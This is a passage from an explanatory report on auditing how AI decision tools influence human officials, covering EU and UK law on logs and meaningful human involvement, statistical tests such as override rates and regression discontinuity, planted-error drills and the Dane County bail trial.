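A permanent chain can also conflict with a legal duty to delete personal data. The usual solution is to keep the text in a separate store and put only its code in the chain, so that the council can delete the text without breaking the chain. But someone could easily work out a short entry from its code, for example by calculating the code for every possible number of hours in a week and finding the one that matches. The software should therefore add a long random number to each entry before calculating the code, and the council should delete that number along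 with the text.

### What recording costs

Timestamps that show whether an officer opened a letter also show which officer is slowest, so managers could use a detailed decision log to monitor staff. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to find supposed overpayments, many employees processed debt notices without a proper review, and the EDPS paper attributes this partly to targets that rewarded volume. If managers at the council set targets from the audit log, officers could leave documents open on their screens to meet them, and the log would no longer be useful as evidence. The council could give auditors coded names and managers only group results, although coded names offer little protection in an office of five people.

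The log also creates another copy of sensitive information. A home-care claim may describe illnesses, family conflict and how somebody uses the toilet. The log can store a reference to the exact version of a medical letter instead of the letter itself, provided the council keeps that version for as long as it keeps the log. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends masking sensitive data that reviewers do not strictly need. Masking protects claimants but can also hide a fact that would have led a reviewer to reject the output, so the log should show what was masked.

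Officers may also write notes mainly to protect themselves. An officer who records 24 hours and then signs 18 creates evidence that a claimant's lawyer could use. Some officers might respond by entering vague initial judgements. Others might refuse to change their first figure even when the output gives them a good reason to, in which case recording it would cause under-reliance. The council can promise not to discipline anyone over an initial judgement, but a court might still see it.

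If the language model used for drafting can also fill in the box for reasons, the log will contain the model's argument under the officer's name. The council could switch off the tool for that box and record whether the officer typed or pasted the text. An officer in a hurry could still type out a reason from another chatbot or repeat the summary on the screen. Asking for short answers about specific documents reduces the temptation, since there is little to draft.

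### What the EU AI Act will require

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its most detailed duties on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or creditworthiness, and some tools that control access to public services. The Act calls the developer of a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Four of the Act's articles are relevant to what to record about each decision.

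| Article | Who has to act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider, with measures for the deployer | Make it possible for people to understand, monitor, override and stop the system |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Give competent people the authority, training and support to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

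None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. They would have started on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities but has no end date for others. A private employer could therefore use a recruitment tool bought in 2026 for many years without coming under these articles, provided its design doesn't change significantly.

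One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised, its system is presumed to comply with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, and that the rest were still in development. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard for what a log should contain.

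Article 12 of the Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires logs of events that help to identify risks and major changes to the system, and to monitor how it works in use. It does not mention the officer's initial judgement or final decision. A regulator could argue that widespread over-reliance is itself a risk, which would make records of both relevant. A provider could reply that the article is about tracing how the system functions, and the wording partly supports this.

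The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page shows that the Act specifies what logs must contain at a minimum for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes some facial recognition. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Under Article 14, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. Such a log would have identified whoever confirmed the match behind the wrongful arrest in Detroit, but it would not have had to record whether they looked at any other evidence.

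Unusually for a law, Article 14 also names automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on its output. General warnings have done little to stop people following wrong outputs, so awareness is a weak remedy. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, CareScore's developer can put a warning in the manual but cannot control how many claims the council gives each officer.

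The council does have that power, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires it to give overseers "the necessary support", which could be read to include enough time. But the article also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and sets no minimum time per case. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns deployers that an organisation chart is not evidence of oversight. It recommends being able to show who reviewed the system's work, what authority the reviewers had, what should trigger an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This advice is sensible for catching malfunctions, but CareScore's suggestion of 14 hours would not have looked abnormal to anyone.

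The six-month minimum is also short for this purpose. An independent reviewer did not overturn one of Cigna's denials until seven months after the test. A council that deletes its logs after six months could have none left when an appeal arrives. The Act requires a longer period if the system's purpose calls for one, and Article 19, in the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, applies the same rule to providers.

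### When a human decision counts as automated

Data protection law already applies to these systems. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with exceptions, to avoid decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them significantly. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a Dutch consultation document, explains this phrase to mean that no human intervened meaningfully. The officer in the example read the file and changed the number, so the award would probably fall outside Article 22.

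A 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay loans, and a lender turned down an applicant with a poor score. Although the lender made the decision, the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, the applicant would have had little protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency could say it had refused nobody.

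The SCHUFA test is close to a test of influence, but the court did not define "strongly". A high rate of agreement with the score would not prove that the lender drew strongly on it. Evidence of what the lender would have decided alone would be much more relevant, but Article 22 does not explicitly require anyone to collect it. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws neglect the quality of human oversight.

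Regulators have tried to fill this gap with guidance, and the Dutch data protection authority published the final version of its own in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority expects human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. By that standard, the officer should have opened the physiotherapist's letter. Unlike a log of CareScore's inputs and outputs, a log of opened documents could prove that the officer did not open it.

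In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with its own test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. People affected by a solely automated decision are entitled to an explanation of it, a chance to contest it and human intervention. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses health data, as a home-care award does. An organisation therefore has good reason to say its staff are meaningfully involved, and a log is one of the few ways to check that claim.

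A parallel test for police forces has been fully in force since 5 February 2026, according to the official text of *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). The 2025 Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services, treating a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives a human no opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. By that standard, the decisions of Cigna's doctors, who spent about a second on each claim, would probably not count as entirely automated.

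The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explains the ordinary test for meaningful human involvement in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance that will inform a statutory code of practice. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO requires active and genuine involvement by someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers and found that they often relied solely on automated recruitment tools without effective oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

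California has two sets of rules, which differ in the automated systems they cover. Its privacy agency's 2025 regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses that use it for significant decisions must comply from January 2027. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The state's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, also cover systems that help a person decide, and require employers to keep the related data for four years. These are better for an auditor because employers must keep records even when a person makes the final decision.

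Most of these tests assess how much the person contributed to a decision, but an auditor of influence needs to know how much the system contributed. Both can contribute a lot to the same decision. The officer in the example spent almost half an hour on the claim, used independent evidence and had full authority to choose any number of hours. That involvement was meaningful by any ordinary standard, but the award still fell by six hours after the output appeared.

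### False assumptions about oversight

The 2025 EDPS paper rejects several assumptions, including that automation does not influence human judgement, that a decision cannot be automated if a human supervises it, and that people with formal authority to override a system will feel free to do so. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it recommends that organisations presume the system is effectively deciding and design their oversight accordingly.

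To illustrate heavy reliance, the paper cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The paper treats this agreement rate only as a reason to ask whether the officers' judgement is independent, and the rate alone supports little more than that.

For tasks that are not urgent, the paper also proposes asking staff for a decision before they see the system's output, so that an organisation can detect automation bias. This is the only suggestion in these texts that directly addresses the auditor's question. The paper presents it partly as a way to reduce the bias, for which the experimental evidence is mixed. The case for using it to measure influence is much stronger.

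The EDPS checklist that followed in 2026 is more conventional. This voluntary self-assessment encourages EU institutions to trace every decision to its grounds, record and analyse all overrides, and review a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%. It also recommends occasionally testing staff without the system, which would help show how their unaided judgement is changing. But it does not include recording staff's initial judgements or their reasons for agreeing with the system. It also suggests using override frequency as a performance indicator, which could backfire if staff learn that managers want a particular number.

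### What a lawful log would miss

If the council keeps only what the AI Act will clearly require, the log for claim 4417 will contain the time, the system version, the inputs and the suggestion of 14 hours. The council will also be able to show that officer 23 had the training and authority to disagree. An auditor who looks up the award in the case database will find 18 hours, four more than CareScore suggested. The claim would count as an override in the claimant's favour and as a sign of healthy independence. But the officer's initial judgement was 24 hours, so the officer had moved six of the ten hours towards the system's suggestion. Only a record of that initial judgement would show this, and none of these laws explicitly requires the council to keep one.

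## What decision logs can and cannot show

An organisation that has never recorded initial judgements may still have years of outputs, final decisions and timestamps. Auditors usually search these records for unexamined acceptance, where staff sign outputs without checking them. The usual indicators are easy to calculate, but every pattern that suggests unexamined acceptance can also appear in a careful office.

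### One override rate, two offices

The override rate is the share of final decisions that differ from the system's output. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for organisations, suggests that where some disagreement would be normal, a rate consistently below 5% may mean that people are rubber-stamping the output or that the system is very accurate.

Suppose two benefits offices, Ashby and Milton, each decide 1,000 claims with a yes-or-no recommendation, and each overrides 50 of them, or 5%. The system is right 95% of the time in Ashby and 80% of the time in Milton. Perfect review would override 50 outputs in Ashby and 200 in Milton. Ashby's rate could therefore be ideal, while Milton's staff must have let at least 150 wrong outputs through, however skilled they are:

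minimum errors left = wrong outputs − overrides

Ashby's staff may also have overridden the wrong 50. For yes-or-no outputs, the total number of errors is:

errors = wrong outputs + overrides − 2 × (overrides of wrong outputs)

If all 50 overrides corrected wrong outputs, no errors remain. If staff chose which outputs to override at random, only two or three overrides corrected an error and the rest introduced new ones, so about 95 errors remain, compared with 50 if nobody had reviewed anything.

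The log rarely contains the system's true accuracy, but an auditor can estimate it by having someone recheck a random sample of claims without seeing the output. The sample has to include agreements, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. At least 150 of Milton's 950 agreements are wrong, so rechecking 100 of them should reveal about 16 or more errors. The same check in Ashby would reveal none if the overrides were ideal and about five if they were random. Finding no errors in 100 agreements would suggest a true error rate below about 3% among agreements.

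Evidence about working conditions can also help to interpret a low override rate. Early statistics from Poland's job centres suggested that clerks overrode just under 1% of the algorithm's profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that they mostly lacked time to consider the decisions and feared repercussions from supervisors. The software recorded each override and prompted the clerk to type a justification, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. These conditions make it much more likely that clerks accepted profiles without examining them than that the algorithm was right 99% of the time.

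### Why frequent overrides prove little

The long record of drug alerts shows that a high override rate is not reliable evidence of independent judgement. When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn of an interaction with another drug, an allergy or an excessive dose. The doctor can usually dismiss the warning and continue.

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of the alerts. The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another.

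Two hospital studies illustrate how much the decisions behind a high override rate can differ. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78% of 4,120 alerts about drugs and kidney function. Reviewers examined 289 of these overrides and judged only 29% appropriate. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that only 7.3% of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, so a doctor who dismissed nearly all of them would usually have been right. The 20 drugs in that study were chosen because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the share of relevant alerts is probably higher in general.

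Some of the variation may come from the reviewers. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found that reviewers within a study agreed closely, but each study set its own criteria. The share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the true alerts. The override rate alone can't reveal this habit, because a doctor who dismisses 80% of alerts unread has the same rate as one who reads every alert and rejects 80%.

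### Time, colleagues, trends and confidence

In an ordinary log, the clearest sign of unexamined acceptance is a decision made faster than anyone could open the file. Cigna's doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per denial, and one former doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." But someone who reads 50 files carefully and then signs them together would leave similar signature timestamps, so the auditor also needs to know when the officer opened each file. Long times are weak evidence of care, so auditors learn more by checking whether time rises with the length of the file. If 200-page claims take no longer than ten-page ones, officers are probably not reading them, unless an index directs them to the few pages that matter.

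Differences between decision-makers are harder to interpret. An officer who overrides 1% of outputs while colleagues override 8% may be accepting outputs without examining them, or may have easier claims. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 4% of painkiller alerts in emergency medicine and 52% in family and internal medicine, but these specialties see different patients. Software settings can also affect override rates. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* found very different override rates at hospitals that used the pumps' safety software about equally often, and suggests that the hospitals had configured it differently.

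Chance alone also produces large gaps between officers' override rates. If every officer has a true override rate of 5%, any one of them will usually record between one and ten overrides in 100 files. A ranking based on a month's work would mostly reflect chance.

A person's override rate may not be fixed, although *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that most studies of judges' responses to algorithms have treated it as fixed. In the kidney study, the 40 prescribers who received more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% for the others. These prescribers may have tired of repeated alerts, or they may have treated more patients whose kidney problems they already knew about.

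A falling override rate could mean growing complacency, an improving system or staff who have learned when the system errs. ThinkTech suggests comparing the rate with a baseline from the start of deployment, when reviewers were more vigilant. But new users may also reject good outputs because they do not yet know the system, so the early rate is not necessarily the right one. A steady rate can be more worrying than a falling one. If Ashby's system deteriorates until it is right only 80% of the time and the override rate stays at 5%, the override chart will not show that Ashby now has the same problem as Milton.

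If the system displays its confidence, an auditor can check whether staff override low-confidence outputs more often. If the system is well calibrated, 40% of outputs marked 60% certain are wrong, compared with 5% of those marked 95% certain. Staff who override 5% of outputs at both levels seem to be ignoring this difference. But it is sensible to follow every output, even those marked 60% certain, if nothing in the files helps staff tell which ones are wrong.

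Logs showing that professionals respond differently to different labels are also ambiguous. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often a hospital's alerts stopped a prescription. "Mandatory" alerts did so 97% of the time, "warnings" 54% and "reminders" 1%. These labels indicate severity rather than confidence, but the rates still don't show whether doctors weighed each alert against the patient's condition or obeyed the label without looking any further.

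### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

None of these indicators estimates what staff would have decided without the output. Comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off gives a better indication, as it did in the study of Virginia's sentencing tool. Suppose a tool labels defendants "high risk" from a score of 50 upwards, and judges detain 30% of those just below the line and 45% of those just above it. The two groups have nearly the same risk, so the label raises the detention rate by about 15 percentage points, provided nothing else changes at 50.

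The comparison has to allow for the fact that detention rises with risk regardless of the cut-off. If the detention rate rises by one percentage point with each point of score, comparing everyone within five points of the cut-off would add about five percentage points to the gap. Analysts therefore use a regression discontinuity design, which fits a separate trend on each side and measures the gap between the two trends at the cut-off.

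*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used this method at Stanford Hospital. Software scored patients' risk of deteriorating from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A score of 65 triggered an alert to the nurse and physician, with instructions to meet and work through a checklist. The analysis covered 963 patients whose highest score was within seven points of that threshold. At the threshold, escalations in care (emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests) were 10.4 percentage points less common with the alert (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

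An auditor could copy the study's three checks:

- Scores did not bunch on one side of 65, which might have meant that staff were adjusting entries to trigger or avoid the alert.
- Patients on the two sides had similar ages and previous illnesses.
- On wards where the software calculated scores without showing them to anyone, outcomes did not clearly jump at 65.

The same score triggered both the alert and the team meeting, so Gallo and colleagues could measure only their combined effect. The outcome also partly reflects clinicians' decisions about when to call the emergency team or transfer a patient. A fall in escalations could mean that patients stayed healthier, or that staff who had just met felt less need to call for help. There was no clear change in deaths.

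If something else already changes at the score cutoff, an auditor can compare the jump in detention rates there before and after judges start seeing the label. Albright calls this "differences-in-discontinuities". Suppose high scorers already faced an extra interview, and the detention rate jumped by five percentage points at the cutoff before judges saw any label. If the jump is now 15 points, the label accounts for about ten of them.

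The estimate applies only near the cut-off, and it measures only the effect of the label. If judges also see the exact score, a 49 or a 51 may itself influence them, and the estimate misses that influence. Some systems have no usable cut-off. A simple decision tree may produce only three different scores, so nobody falls just above or below the cut-off, although *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) extends the approach to algorithms that combine many inputs. A tool that suggests a number of care hours or drafts a letter has no cut-off.

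### Rotas, outages and launch dates

If a rota assigns claims to officers at random, their caseloads differ only by chance, which removes the excuse that one officer had easier files. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, suggests randomly assigning advisers to students to separate the effect of the advisers' discretion from that of the tool. A random rota shows how differently officers use the same outputs, but estimating the tool's influence requires some officers to work without it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2009 pilot in which researchers randomised which caseworkers could see a tool's recommendations of employment programmes. Caseworkers who saw the recommendations largely ignored them.

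Outages also let an auditor compare decisions made with and without the tool. If awards average 18 hours a week with the tool and 20 during its outages, the tool may be lowering them by about two hours. The auditor should check that officers did not save difficult claims until the tool returned, and that the outages did not coincide with unusually busy days. Officers who have used the tool for a year may also have learned to decide much as it would recommend, even when it is unavailable, in which case the comparison understates its full effect.

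The date of introduction is usually easier to find. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) examines a large Texas county that introduced risk scores overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5% and bail without a money requirement rose by 6.5%, but neither change lasted beyond two months. An audit in the first month would have detected the influence but not that it was temporary.

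Liu and colleagues warn that new tools often arrive with other reforms, which makes their effects hard to separate. Introducing a tool in stages, as Stanford Hospital did with its alerts in January, May and October 2021, provides a comparison. The order should be random if possible, because otherwise a manager may give the tool to the office with the worst backlog first.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

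These comparisons estimate influence, but they do not show whether the decisions improved. To judge that, an auditor needs outcomes, and the decision often determines which outcomes anyone can see. For example, nobody can observe whether a detained person would have reoffended if released, or whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the "selective labels" problem.

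A decision log makes some overrides look much worse than others because it cannot show what detained people would have done if released. Suppose judges override 100 recommendations to detain, and 20 of the people they release are rearrested. The log contains 20 apparent mistakes. The judges also override 100 recommendations to release. Even if 80 of the people they detain would not have been rearrested, the log contains no mistakes. Managers who judge overrides by recorded failures would therefore encourage judges to detain more people.

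An auditor can estimate a detained person's risk by looking at similar people whom other judges released. But people who look alike on paper may differ in risk, because a judge may have detained someone for a threat made in the courtroom that isn't in the record. This problem is smaller when cases are assigned to judges almost at random, as in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, but the auditor must still make assumptions about people whom almost every judge detains.

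Even a recorded outcome can mislead. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk by VioGén, Spain's domestic violence system, and 14% of those rated at low risk later reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed, 55 of the victims had one of these two ratings.

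These figures are a strong reason to investigate, but they do not show how many scores the police should have overridden. A review that starts with killings leaves out the women with the same ratings who came to no further harm. Successful police protection can also make a high-risk woman's score look like a false alarm, because she suffers no further violence.

Liu and colleagues add that outcomes depend partly on chance. A judge who reasonably releases five people, each with a 20% risk of rearrest, should expect one rearrest. The recorded outcome may also be a poor substitute for the one that matters, since rearrest depends on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

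### Comparing reasons with the system's text

If officers write reasons, an auditor can measure how much of the wording comes from the system's output. A simple method is to count the reasons that share a run of, say, six words with its summary of the same claim. Some matches will be stock phrases, so the auditor should also compare each reason with the summary of a different, randomly chosen claim. If 40% of reasons match the summary of their own claim and 25% match that of another claim, the excess is 15 percentage points.

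Some of this excess may come from the file, because the officer and the system can both quote the same medical letter. The auditor should therefore ignore any phrase that appears in the documents. A copied mistake is stronger evidence. If the summary includes a fall in March that appears nowhere in the file, and the officer's reasons mention it, the officer almost certainly took it from the summary.

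Even so, copying does not prove influence, since an officer who had already decided on 18 hours might copy a well-written sentence to save time. A tool trained on the office's old letters will also produce text like its officers' own, so similar wording may not have been copied.

Reasons chosen from a menu give auditors even less to compare. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common choices such as "Will monitor" gave little insight into why clinicians overrode alerts. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 blood-pressure alerts, most often choosing "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". In typed comments, they gave other reasons, including that the patient could not tolerate the drug or that another doctor was responsible. A menu choice can still be useful if it states a planned action, such as repeating the measurement, because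 the auditor can check whether anyone did it.

### When to start an inquiry

No single override rate is a good trigger. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* similarly argues that no fixed audit percentage suits every decision, and that a new model, a spike in overrides or unexpected differences between groups of customers should increase scrutiny. The results that most deserve an inquiry are those that are hard to explain innocently:

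- A blind recheck finds clearly more wrong outputs than staff overrode, as it would in Milton.
- The system's accuracy falls and overrides do not rise.
- Staff sign many decisions faster than they could open the file, and the log contains no earlier reading.
- Staff override correct outputs as often as wrong ones.
- Officers who receive claims at random differ by more than chance would produce.
- Decisions jump at a cut-off by more than the organisation intended the label to move them.
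- Written reasons repeat errors that appear only in the output.

The inquiry should examine the system and the workload before the individual. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert about unverified medication lists that fired by accident when an outpatient clinician opened a patient's record, so clinicians who dismissed it were responding to a design fault.

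Managers should not respond by setting a target for overrides. An Ashby officer who overrides 2% of outputs and has to reach 5% could reject three more in every 100 at random. Almost all of those outputs would be correct, so the officer would meet the target by making more mistakes.

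## Testing influence with planted errors and withheld outputs

An auditor can resolve much of the ambiguity in a decision log by changing what some staff see. A planted error is a deliberately wrong output, inserted to test whether the decision-maker catches it. A withheld output is one that the system produces and logs but does not show. Withholding outputs by random assignment lets the auditor compare decisions made with and without them.

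*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) calls a test with planted errors a "reliance drill" and compares it to the fake scam emails that companies send to find out whether employees will click on them. The paper defines over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem one would solve better alone. An auditor therefore needs to count the errors staff miss and also find out whether they could have got those cases right without the AI's output.

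### Planting errors without harming anyone

Suppose the council that uses CareScore to suggest hours of home care wants to test its officers. The safest way is to use closed claims:

1. Two senior officers work out the correct award for each claim without seeing any output.
2. The auditor puts one mistake into the output for some claims and leaves the others unchanged.
3. The software mixes these claims into officers' ordinary queues, with the usual deadlines, and blocks any letter from going out.
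4. A second group of officers decides the same claims with no output.
5. The auditor records each award and which documents the officer opened, then tells the officer about the test.

Suppose officers correct 60% of the planted errors, while officers without the output get 85% of the same claims right. The wrong outputs then lower accuracy by 25 percentage points. The results on unchanged claims are also needed, because an officer who rejects every output will catch every planted error. The list of opened documents helps explain the misses by showing whether an officer never opened the medical letter, or read it and still believed the summary.

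Choosing which errors to plant is hard. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a set of 100 errors planted in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that the models caught them easily, and making better ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests an AI reviewer with subtler errors in financial briefs, such as a figure from an earlier period, another company's figure or two swapped digits. Similar errors would suit a test in a benefits office, where a summary could give the hours from last year's assessment, include another claimant's diagnosis or leave out a recent fall.

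The system's own past mistakes are probably the best source of planted errors, because they are the ones staff will meet again. Hunter and colleagues suggest telling a language model to give a false but convincing answer, and show that this works on a medical exam question. This method is quick, but a model told to mislead may make different mistakes from one told to help.

Officers may recognise closed claims or take less care with them, so testing on live work is more realistic. In an example from Hunter and colleagues, doctors use AI to draft replies to patients' emails, and about one draft in 1,000 contains a planted medical error. The software prevents any email from going out during the drill, and a doctor can suspend drills if a message is urgent. Hunter and colleagues recommend a separate training environment when a mistake could be irreversible or there is no time to intervene. They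 propose a trial with about 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce over-reliance, but report no results.

### Fake guns in real luggage

Airports have much more experience with planted errors. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration would soon introduce Threat Image Projection. This software adds pictures of guns and other dangerous items to X-ray images of passengers' bags, records whether the screener reacts and then reveals that the item was fake.

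Real threats are so rare that screeners become less likely to report one when it appears. Researchers call this the prevalence effect, and it also occurs in other visual searches. The fake images counteract it by making screeners see threats more often, and they give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get.

This creates a problem for an auditor who only wants to measure. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) notes that test cases can change how often people encounter a rare event even though its real frequency stays the same. If CareScore is wrong once in 100 claims but half the outputs in a test session are wrong, officers will be on their guard and will probably catch a larger share of errors than they do in ordinary work. An airport can avoid this problem by running the tests permanently, so that screeners are just as alert when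 a real gun comes through.

Knowing about a test could also make people more careful, though there seems to be little direct evidence of how much. The US officials expected the fake images to increase diligence, and QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* lists greater vigilance among the benefits, but QinetiQ manages the images for the UK and may not be impartial. An employer could measure the effect by announcing the test to a random half of its teams. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a procedure for checking AI judgements in science, includes a similar comparison between neutral and announced conditions. If the teams that know about the test catch 80% of errors and the others catch 60%, staff can find many of the errors they normally miss, so more training would be a poor remedy.

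### Why 20 planted errors cannot rank staff

Suppose an officer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the officer could be poor or quite good at catching errors. If ten officers all have a true catch rate of 60%, chance alone will typically give the highest scorer about 15 of 20 and the lowest about nine. A manager might then reward one and retrain the other, even though both are equally good at catching errors.

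| Planted errors | Caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 (60%) | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 60 (60%) | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 (60%) | 55% to 65% |

Realistic testing rates make this worse. If one in 1,000 drafts contained a planted error, a doctor who handles 50 AI-drafted emails a day would see about one error a month and would need 20 months to see 20. A hospital with 100 such doctors would collect about 100 results in the first month, enough for a rough estimate for the hospital but not for any one doctor.

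*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* reaches a similar conclusion about airports. It recommends pooling data until the sample is large enough, using a large, representative library of threat images, and allowing for differences in difficulty. A knife, for example, is harder to see edge-on or in a crowded bag. An error is likewise harder to find in a 200-page claim than in a ten-page one, so the auditor should assign the test claims to officers at random.

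### Showing the output in a random half of cases

Planted errors show how people respond to wrong outputs, but most outputs are right. An organisation can measure the influence of a system's ordinary outputs, without planting errors, by generating and logging an output for every case and randomly choosing whether to show it to the decision-maker.

Suppose a clinic does this with a tool that advises on specialist referrals. Doctors refer 34% of the 1,000 patients whose output they see and 28% of the 1,000 whose output the software withholds. The influence on the referral rate is 6 percentage points, and the uncertainty is:

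1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 1,000 + 0.28 × 0.72 / 1,000) = 0.04

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 2 to 10 points. Halving its width would take four times as many patients.

However, doctors can tell when the output is missing, and they may work harder or ask a colleague. As with comparisons during outages, the 6 points don't include any lasting change in how doctors decide without the tool.

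### The Dane County trial

A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran this test on real bail decisions from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score the risk that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge can require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court.

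A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only in even-numbered cases. Prosecutors did not know the next number, so they could not steer a case into either group. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family.

The published analyses use interim data on 1,891 people, counting only each person's first arrest in the study so that earlier hearings would be less likely to affect the result. The percentages below come from the counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

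| Judge's decision | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

When judges saw the tool's recommendation, their decisions matched it 5.6 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval about 2 to 10). The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, because judges required it more often when the tool recommended it and apparently less often when the tool did not. An auditor who compared only the overall rates would have concluded that the tool had no influence. Withheld outputs are therefore worth logging, because auditors cannot compare cases by recommendation without them.

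Imai and colleagues also found evidence, which they call only suggestive, that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky.

### Did the score improve decisions?

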